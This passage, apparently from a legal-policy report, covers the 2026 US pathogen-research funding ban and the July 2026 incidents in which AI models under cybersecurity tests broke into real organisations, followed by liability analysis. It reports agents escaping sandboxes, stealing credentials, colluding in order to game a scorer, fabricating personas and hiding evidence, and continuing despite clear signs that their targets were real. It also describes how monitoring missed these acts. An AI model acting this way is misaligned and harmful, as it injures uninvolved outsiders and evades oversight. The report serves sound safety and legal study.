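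These penalties could be much larger than anything a court has made a laboratory pay over an escape. A university that receives $100 million a year in federal life-science grants could lose $500 million over five years, 200 times the settlement in the Army's anthrax case. The government would not have to prove that anyone fell ill. But an institution that follows the rules and still has an accident faces no penalty, however many people the accident harms.

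Institutions also risk a lawsuit for fraud. Grant agreements must state that following the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording is meant to make it easier to sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages for fraud against the government. An institution that knowingly gave a false assurance to keep a grant could owe far more than the grant was worth.

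Separate rules cover accident reports. In an August 2026 draft policy, NIH (2026) proposed extending its guidelines on genetic engineering, which date from 1976, to research on natural disease agents. Institutions would have to report every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4, every suspected laboratory infection, and any release that might endanger the community. Under the current guidelines, anyone can request incident reports through freedom-of-information law. Such a report could give someone suing a laboratory their first evidence from outside the defendant's own files.

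### Research without federal money

The ban applies only to federal funding, and its effect on privately funded research depends on where the research takes place. A university that receives any federal life-science money has to look for dangerous work in all its laboratories, including those that a company or charity pays for, and report it to the government once a year. The university does not have to stop the work, though the policy "strongly" encourages it to have procedures for doing so. Agencies may treat the reports as confidential business information, so people living near the laboratory may never hear about the work.

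A company that receives no federal money doesn't have to report anything. The policy encourages it to adopt equivalent precautions and warns that failing to do so may count against it if it later seeks a federal grant or contract.

Other federal law covers only part of this gap. The Congressional Research Service found no general laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties. The main exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. A private laboratory that enhanced an unlisted virus could fall outside the programme.

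The government accepts that it needs new legislation to stop this research everywhere. The 2025 order required a strategy for research without federal funding, and any necessary legislative proposal, by 1 November 2025. The July 2026 policy, issued more than eight months after that deadline, provided only for a working group to explore the options.

The same gap affects the supply of synthetic DNA, a common starting point for building or altering a virus. Suppliers may be the only outsiders able to notice what a private laboratory is making. In November 2026, 15 months late, the White House issued rules requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers with only private customers still do not have to screen orders. Bills in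 both houses of Congress address the problem, and NTI wants them combined into a law covering every supplier.

Britain regulates whoever holds the pathogen. Merial, a private company, needed a government licence for its foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright, and the University of Birmingham was prosecuted under a law that applies to employers in general. This avoids the American gap, but how well licensing works depends on the quality of inspections, as the leaking drains at Pirbright showed.

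### The case for the ban and the case against

The government argues that some experiments are so dangerous that no likely benefit could justify them. When Trump signed the order in 2025, Bhattacharya said that this research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident. The policy contains no estimate of that risk. A ban is easy to defend if Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are right, but if Fouchier's are, it gives up useful research to avoid a negligible danger.

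Even some supporters of tighter rules find the boundaries unclear. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said that the ways of applying the policy ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". For example, companies routinely grow a virus in the presence of a new antiviral drug to see how resistance develops, and making a virus resistant to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the ban applies then depends on how serious the consequences could be. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh any contribution to new medicines against the possible harm. A lenient official could use that footnote to approve almost any drug study, but a strict one could stop even a routine test.

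Abandoning lists makes a policy somewhat vaguer. A scientist can check a list in a minute, but a list omits any microbe that nobody thought to include. The 2014 funding pause, for example, covered only flu, SARS and MERS. Category 2 of the 2024 policy had already addressed this problem for pandemic pathogens by not relying on a list. The new policy extends that approach to every agent that harms people, animals or plants. This creates many more borderline cases, and the policy severely penalizes mistakes in judging them.

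Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research. That intention is hard to prove, and the government denies it. But an honest scientist who can lose five years of funding for failing to recognise a dangerous result has good reason to choose a different subject. Clear guidance with worked examples would reduce this fear. The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, and the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until its own requirements were in place.

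The American Society for Microbiology also warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to the next outbreak. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. The government replies that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. That protects vaccine development better than it protects the basic research that might show which vaccine to make. How much the country loses depends mostly on whether scientists can learn anything from enhanced viruses that they cannot learn from safer experiments, which Kawaoka and Lipsitch have long disputed.

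In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. P3CO's record of four reviews in seven years is a fairly good answer to that question and a good argument for an independent board, but it does not show that a ban was also necessary.

The work may also move abroad or to US companies that fund projects the NIH has to refuse. The administration has called on other countries to adopt similar restrictions, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*, but it cannot compel them. The ban should still reduce the total amount of this research, because the NIH is the largest funder in the field and few companies have a commercial reason to replace it. But the projects that move will be harder for the US government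 to monitor.

### What an injured person gains

Neither the 2025 order nor the July 2026 policy sets up a compensation fund for victims, requires laboratories to carry insurance or changes what a claimant has to prove. The 2024 policy's duties for scientists, institutions and funding agencies did not include any of these measures either. Any damages under the False Claims Act would go to the government, except for a share paid to a whistleblower who brought the case. The order also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so the neighbour in the torn-glove example could not sue a laboratory just for breaking the order.

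The July 2026 policy might indirectly help that neighbour if the laboratory belonged to the federal government. The policy would specifically require the laboratory's scientists to stop and report work that had become dangerous. If a scientist ignored this requirement, the government would find it harder to have the case dismissed, because the discretionary-function exception does not protect violations of specific requirements.

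The policy could also help a claimant bring a strict liability claim against a private laboratory. One of the judges in the EcoHealth cases counted the value of the research against such a claim. A claimant could now reply that the US government considers the most dangerous experiments unjustified "in any circumstance". A judge would not have to agree, but the laboratory would have to explain why the government was wrong.

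The policy treats trade losses as serious enough to justify banning an experiment. Yet if a privately funded laboratory runs that experiment and the virus escapes, businesses that lose only money, such as the shopkeeper's, will probably still have no claim.

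## July 2026: AI models under test attack outside systems

In July 2026, the US government stopped funding the most dangerous pathogen experiments. That same month, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each discovered that AI models they were testing had attacked, or tried to attack, outside computer systems. Meta and Google later admitted to similar cases.

### Dangerous-capability tests

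To find out what harm a model could do in cybersecurity, testers usually have it attack an invented target. In these tests, the model usually runs as an agent, meaning that it can use software tools and work through many steps on its own. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, it must break into the target and retrieve a secret piece of text. Developers use the results to decide how strong the released product's safeguards need to be.

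Those safeguards come in layers. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use separate programs called classifiers to block dangerous activity that the training misses, and use monitoring to alert staff to anything else. Testers remove some or all of these safeguards to measure what the model is able to do. If a model refuses to break into a computer, testers can't tell whether it could have done so, and users sometimes find ways around refusals.

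Once the safeguards are off, the public's safety depends on isolating the model in a "sandbox", a virtual computer that should give it no uncontrolled route to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". But developers run these tests because they don't yet know what a new model can do, so they can't be sure how strong the sandbox has to be.

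### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release did most of the attacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, both ran without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review that protect its products.

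The models got past the isolation and reached the public internet on 8 July. Hugging Face's forensic reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was still the evening of 8 July in California, so the two companies' dates agree. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was on 13 July. Hugging Face estimated that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days.

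In that time the agents ran commands on 41 of the company's dataset servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took passwords and keys for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They copied private test data, some of it from a user's account, and put part of it in public datasets. They altered one private repository, but the change never reached the working product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on.

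Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents stored stolen material in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI has not named, and took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

Most of the known harm was stolen information and the cost of cleaning up. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

### Who noticed

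Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI software that sifts its security alerts. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running it. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. The investigators then switched to a freely available model on their own machines.

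OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to strange activity in the company's research network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

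The source therefore stayed unknown for a week after the intrusion ended. Identifying it might have taken longer if the agents had not also been active on OpenAI's own network, because that activity, not the attack on Hugging Face, triggered the alert on 19 July.

The details came out slowly. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI described part of the incident at a security conference on 5 August and published the report on 26 August.

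### The earlier warnings

OpenAI had warning signs for two months. On 8 May an agent in training tried to get around its isolation and failed. By 26 May other agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. The security team found that agents had taken control of the service. The team then shut it down and closed the route they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The managers who handled the crash had not understood that agents were passing messages to one another, although the internal team had seen this in May.

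OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly in how much blame it accepts. The technical report says the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". The difference might well matter to a court deciding whether OpenAI was careless.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying exactly what the agents had done. Still, there were many signs of misconduct for even a much worse monitor to find.

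### What the outside reviewers concluded

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, for which the researchers took no payment from the company.

They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They already knew how to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. According to OpenAI, its scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing.

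The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Most joined anyway because it might help the other agents, but a few refused.

Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page review does not examine the incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review, although the reviewers were satisfied that they had disclosed any important removals.

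The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is believable because it embarrasses the company, but it left out some of what the company's agents had done. In September, three outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of these incidents, includes their report and notes that the attack had not been disclosed before.

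OpenAI responded by shutting down the research model and pausing some training of models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under that rule, staff would have had to stop the test after the alarm on 27 June.

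### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. On 27 July it told the organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it told the public.

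Irregular, an outside company, built the tests. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. The models kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

The damage differed from case to case:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its invented target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
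- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

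Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. But when researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most replays.

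In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It has agreed to an eight-week review by METR, with an option to extend. METR will have access to records from outside the dates of the incidents, which is broader access than OpenAI gave.

### Meta and Google

Meta's case became public on 5 August. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and, according to an anonymous source, changed its internal systems. According to CTV News, Meta confirmed that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that it was investigating. In its statement, as reporters quoted it, Meta addressed the internet connection but not which safeguards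 were off.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models took no information. Google said the models withdrew each time they worked out that the company was real. Google had known about the incidents since July but thought they did not warrant an announcement because they had caused no harm. It confirmed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

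Google may be right that nobody suffered, though Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution. Anthropic's first account also relied on what the models appeared to believe, and it changed after a fuller investigation.

OpenAI has disclosed a similar case at Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website that had the same name as an invented target. Mistakes at one contractor have therefore affected four of the largest AI developers.

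### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. From 25 to 28 July it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

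In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

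AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. By then the activity had continued for up to three days, because nobody was watching the test as it ran. The test had started four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests.

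Some prompts contained an error that made the challenge look impossible to solve without going outside it, which may have encouraged the agents to do so. But the error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI published its account on 5 August. It soon scanned about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour and is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI stressed that its test conditions differed from ordinary commercial use. iTnews adds that Anthropic does supply Mythos 5 without the classifiers used on its generally available models, but only to invited organisations doing defensive security work.

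### What the cases share and where they differ

| Tester | How the models reached the internet | Reported harm | Public disclosure by the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Got past the isolation | Code, data and credentials taken | 8 days after the intrusion ended |
| Anthropic (first three) | Misconfiguration | Credentials and data taken, records deleted | About 3 months after the earliest |
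| Meta | Misconfiguration | Internal systems changed, according to one source | Alongside a press report |
| Google | Misconfiguration | None, according to Google | About 4 months later, after a press inquiry |
| AISI | Deliberate access | None found | 8 days after the test ended |

Only the OpenAI models had to defeat working isolation. In AISI's test, nothing blocked the models from reaching the internet. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that people had lumped together quite different failures. He thought what they had in common was a lack of monitoring.

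Researchers disagree about how much to blame the models. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the magazine. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that models from several developers kept choosing approaches nobody had authorised. Mitchell's explanation fits a model that attacks the wrong company because of a shared name, but fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because those agents had recognised that the target was off limits.

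OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reduced the models' safeguards, which probably contributed a lot to the attacks. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. When OpenAI restored ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. This evidence comes from the developers themselves, but it suggests that the tests were much more dangerous to outsiders than ordinary use of the same models.

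None of those outsiders had agreed to take part. The maintainer was reviewing code for a public project, and Hugging Face was hosting files. They could not take precautions against a test they did not know about. Whether anyone owes them compensation is a separate legal question.

The victims also depended on the testers to find out what had happened. The two organisations that Anthropic reached might never have known about the break-ins if Anthropic had not searched its records. Regulators may not fill this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help, because its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. But few victims could reconstruct more than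 17,000 actions by an unknown attacker, as Hugging Face's staff did.

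## 2026: who is liable when an AI model under test causes harm

By early December 2026, none of the companies that AI models broke into during tests was known to have sued the developer or settled with it. Hugging Face had the most obvious claim, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had no plans to sue (Independent Tribune, *When AI goes rogue*). So no court has decided what a company in that position could recover. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

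Suppose a developer tests a model with its safeguards off, and the model breaks into a small payroll company's computers, copies passwords and deletes some customer records. The company spends $300,000 on investigators, rebuilt machines and new passwords, and $200,000 on recreating the records. It loses another $500,000 because customers leave. The company knows who caused its $1 million loss, but to recover the money it still needs a legal claim that fits what happened.

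### The Morris worm

A person who did what the model did would probably have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The Act also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator, as *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains. A business normally has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. It can then recover the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring its data, but lost revenue counts only if it results from an interruption of service. The payroll company could claim at least $500,000 this way, most of which it might not be able to recover under negligence law, but it would have difficulty proving intent.

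The leading appeal on intent concerned an experiment that got out of control. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak the security of the early internet was without disrupting it, so he designed the worm to check whether each computer already had a copy and usually move on if it did. An administrator could have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely report that it had a copy, so Morris had the worm install a new one anyway one time in seven.

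Morris's worm copied itself so often that it crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. A jury convicted Morris in 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

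Morris appealed, arguing that the government should have had to prove he meant to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York disagreed, holding that the word "intentionally" in the Act applied to accessing a computer, not to the damage that followed. An earlier version had repeated the mental requirement before the part about damage, and Congress had removed the repetition. The court upheld the conviction because Morris had meant to enter computers without permission.

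Congress has since rewritten this part of the Act, which now has separate offences for causing damage intentionally, recklessly, or without any fault as to the damage. The last two still require intentional access without authorisation.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a developer could be liable for recklessness if it disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to an outside network. They think the Morris case would help a victim, because the worm did its damage without further direction from its author.

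The Morris ruling is less helpful than some suggest. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers and misjudged how badly it would affect them, whereas a developer running a test aims its model at an invented target and misjudges where the model will go. Under the ruling, the developer could not defend itself by saying it never meant to cause damage. It could still say it never meant to enter the payroll company's computers, and a finding that it was reckless about damage would not defeat that defense.

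Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a carmaker's remote software update caused unintended damage to a customer's car. A federal judge found that the customer had adequately alleged intent, but the carmaker had at least chosen to send the update to customers' cars.

The payroll company could try to show that the developer was wilfully blind, meaning that it strongly suspected its model would break into outside systems and deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support, because its staff resumed the tests even though they knew that agents had reached the internet. However, the staff had first closed the route they knew about, which looks more like a careless attempt to prevent an intrusion than a decision to ignore one.

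A bolder argument would rely on the reasoning of OpenAI's agents, many of which wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task. If employees had written the same thing at work, a court could often treat their knowledge as the company's. No established rule extends this to software, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no court has decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system.

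Recent developments have not settled who is liable. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, but the order does not change what prosecutors have to prove. In August a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts. As Independent Tribune notes, those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on a model that chose its own target. The Act also bars civil claims for negligent software design, and a developer would surely cite that exclusion in its defense.

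Britain has a similar gap. The basic offence under its Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that could do real harm should also be an offence.

### Was the developer careless?

Negligence seems a better fit because it does not require intent. The payroll company would start in a stronger position than the people who sued EcoHealth over COVID-19. The developer ran the test itself, just as the factories in the drinking-water case handled their own chemicals, and the number of claimants would be limited. In a state like Florida, where a foreseeable risk normally creates a duty of care, the company would have a good argument that the developer owed it that duty.

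Each incident also makes foreseeability easier to prove. A developer whose model escaped early in 2026 might have argued that nobody expected it. Mishcon de Reya thinks the next organisation will find that argument harder to make, given the attention the Hugging Face attack received.

The standard of care is less certain, because few people have run such tests and no settled practice exists. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all ran tests without monitoring them closely in real time, so a developer could argue that it did what everyone else did. US courts treat that as evidence, but not as conclusive. In a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm after their crews, who had no working radios, missed the weather forecasts. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow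 to adopt a sensible precaution.

The claimant's best evidence would be the warnings and precautions that the developer already had before the accident. OpenAI had software that could check its agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct but did not switch it on. A claimant usually cannot use a later improvement, such as OpenAI's new rule on pausing after an alert, to prove earlier carelessness. US courts generally exclude that evidence so that defendants are not afraid to fix problems. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. This record can help to defeat a claim of recklessness, but it could also hurt a developer that identified a risk and did little about it.

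### Causation, with records

The payroll company's greatest advantage over the victim of a virus is in proving causation. Computers automatically record much of what happens on them, while no one records the everyday contacts that spread a virus. Records at both Hugging Face and OpenAI pointed to OpenAI's agents, and few victims of a laboratory escape have had evidence this direct.

Many of the records belong to the developer, and a victim that never discovers the break-in cannot ask for them. Prosecutors acted early in the OpenAI case. In August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.

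The developer could also blame others. If the payroll company had ignored a software update that would have kept the model out, a court could reduce its damages. If a contractor had misconfigured the test, as Irregular did for Anthropic, the developer might blame the contractor. Experts cited by Independent Tribune say a claimant could sue several companies over one break-in, and those companies could then sue each other. The farmers at Pirbright faced two defendants who each blamed somebody else, but the farmers had no logs to show whose virus had escaped.

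The payroll company's customers would have a harder time. Suppose a criminal empties a customer's bank account a year later, using details the model had copied into a public dataset. The customer would have to show that the details came from this break-in and not from one of the many others in which thieves have stolen similar data.

### Is it only money?

A negligence claim may still fail if the loss is purely financial. California law would often matter, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. In 2015 a leak at a gas storage site drove thousands of people in Los Angeles from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The state's highest court ruled in 2019 that the gas company did not have to compensate businesses that had lost only money. The English farmers with healthy animals lost their case under the same rule.

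The payroll company is not in quite the same position, because the model entered its own computers. It resembles the farmer whose own cattle caught the virus more than the auctioneer with no cattle. But the courts would still have to decide what the model had damaged:

| Loss | Amount | Prospects in negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Recreating deleted records | $200,000 | Fair, if the court treats data as property |
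| Investigators, rebuilt machines, new passwords | $300,000 | Uncertain, because most of the equipment still works |
| Customers who left | $500,000 | Poor, unless the loss follows from property damage |

The middle row is awkward because a lock is physically undamaged after a thief copies the key, yet its owner sensibly replaces it. Most of Hugging Face's known losses were of this kind. Businesses that merely relied on the payroll company and could not pay their staff on time would be in the shopkeeper's position and would probably recover nothing in negligence.

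Contracts could help some of them. A customer may be able to claim from the payroll company under its service agreement, and the payroll company could then add that sum to its own claim. But the payroll company has no contract with the developer. It never agreed to take part in the test, so it had no chance to negotiate who would pay if something went wrong.

### Ramakrishnan's two changes to negligence

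*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes keeping negligence as the main liability rule for advanced AI, with two changes. One would widen the duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing.

A break-in is a good example, since a human hacker who did the same thing would commit a crime. Under this proposal the payroll company could claim the whole $1 million if it proved the rest of its case, without having to argue about whether a password is property. The proposal also limits the number of claims better than a general right to compensation for lost money would, because most careless accidents do not resemble crimes. It is less clear how far the duty would extend beyond the company the model attacked. The businesses that could not pay their staff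 also lost money because of conduct that resembles a crime, so judges would still have to decide who could claim.

Ramakrishnan's other change would make carelessness easier to prove. Under the malfunction doctrine in product liability law, if the brakes on a new car fail for no apparent reason, a jury may infer a defect even though nobody can identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would extend this doctrine to negligence. If a model does something like an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safe performance people are entitled to expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

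The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care. But a judge could not dismiss the case merely because the payroll company had been unable to find the particular mistake. This is important when the evidence consists of a developer's internal records and a model that even its makers do not fully understand.

Courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself already. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that a court may reasonably infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's data. The usual rule allows this inference for accidents that ordinarily do not happen without negligence. That rule is harder to apply when an AI model escapes, because nobody knows how often this happens to careful developers, whereas people know roughly how often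 careful drivers run red lights. A doctrine based on how the model behaved would avoid that difficulty.

Testing complicates the inference, because the developer had told the model to hack something and had removed its refusals so that it would. The developer might therefore argue that the model worked as intended but reached the wrong target. That should not defeat the inference, because the public is entitled to expect a test to stay inside its test environment. But it does suggest that the malfunction may be in the test's isolation rather than in the model.

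Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them. In July, Anthropic searched its own test records and told companies about break-ins they had not noticed, which gave those companies grounds to sue. A developer more worried about lawsuits might not have searched. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks liability cannot replace regulation, and wants officials or independent experts to check how developers investigate their risks.

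### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks negligence law requires victims to prove too much. The main objection in Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) is that a claimant has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, deciding not to build or release the system does not count as one. A developer that took every known precaution could therefore hurt people and owe them nothing, like the careful laboratory in Shavell's analysis.

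Weil suggests that courts treat the training and release of unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, and therefore subject to strict liability, as blasting is. Weil relies on the newer version of the test for abnormally dangerous activities, which considers only the risk that remains despite reasonable care and how common the activity is. A legislature could also impose strict liability by statute.

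How common the activity is depends again on how the judge describes it. Many people use AI models, but only a few organisations remove the safeguards from the most capable ones and ask them to attack computers. The narrow description favours the claimant. The events of July help the claimant less on whether care can remove the risk, because better monitoring and a correctly configured network would probably have prevented most of the break-ins. A developer could argue that these were ordinary accidents caused by carelessness.

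The payroll company would face another obstacle because the test refers to a risk of physical harm. Strict liability might apply if a model disabled a hospital's equipment and injured patients, but copied passwords are not physical harm. The company's strict liability claim could therefore fail even if a court found the activity abnormally dangerous.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. The EcoHealth cases partly support his view, since the judges counted the value of research against the claimants. Calo expects victims to have to prove negligence, which is harder while ideas about reasonable precautions are still forming. But he thinks negligence liability can still push developers towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

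Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for a related reason. Other people also benefit from a useful model, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit might abandon work that was worth doing. This concern is reasonable for a widely used product but weaker for a test whose risk the developer could have reduced by isolating the model properly, because the public loses little when a test takes longer to set up.

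### Paying for a disaster that has not happened

Neither form of liability deals with harm too large for the developer to pay for. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI may come from disasters that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody alive to sue it. If so, a developer that pays in full for every small accident would still ignore most of the risk it creates.

Weil's answer is to charge for the large risk when a small accident reveals it. A court would add punitive damages, which are damages on top of compensation, to the award for an accident related to the possible disaster. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for one claimant's share, *S*:

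*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

Suppose that the model that attacked the payroll company also carried a 1 in 1 million chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, far more than its developer could pay. The terms would then have these values:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Expected harm that nobody could collect | $10 million |
| *CP* | This claimant's compensation | $1 million |
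| *CT* | Expected compensation for all claimants | $5 million |
| *EP* | How closely the large risk follows this kind of accident | 1 |
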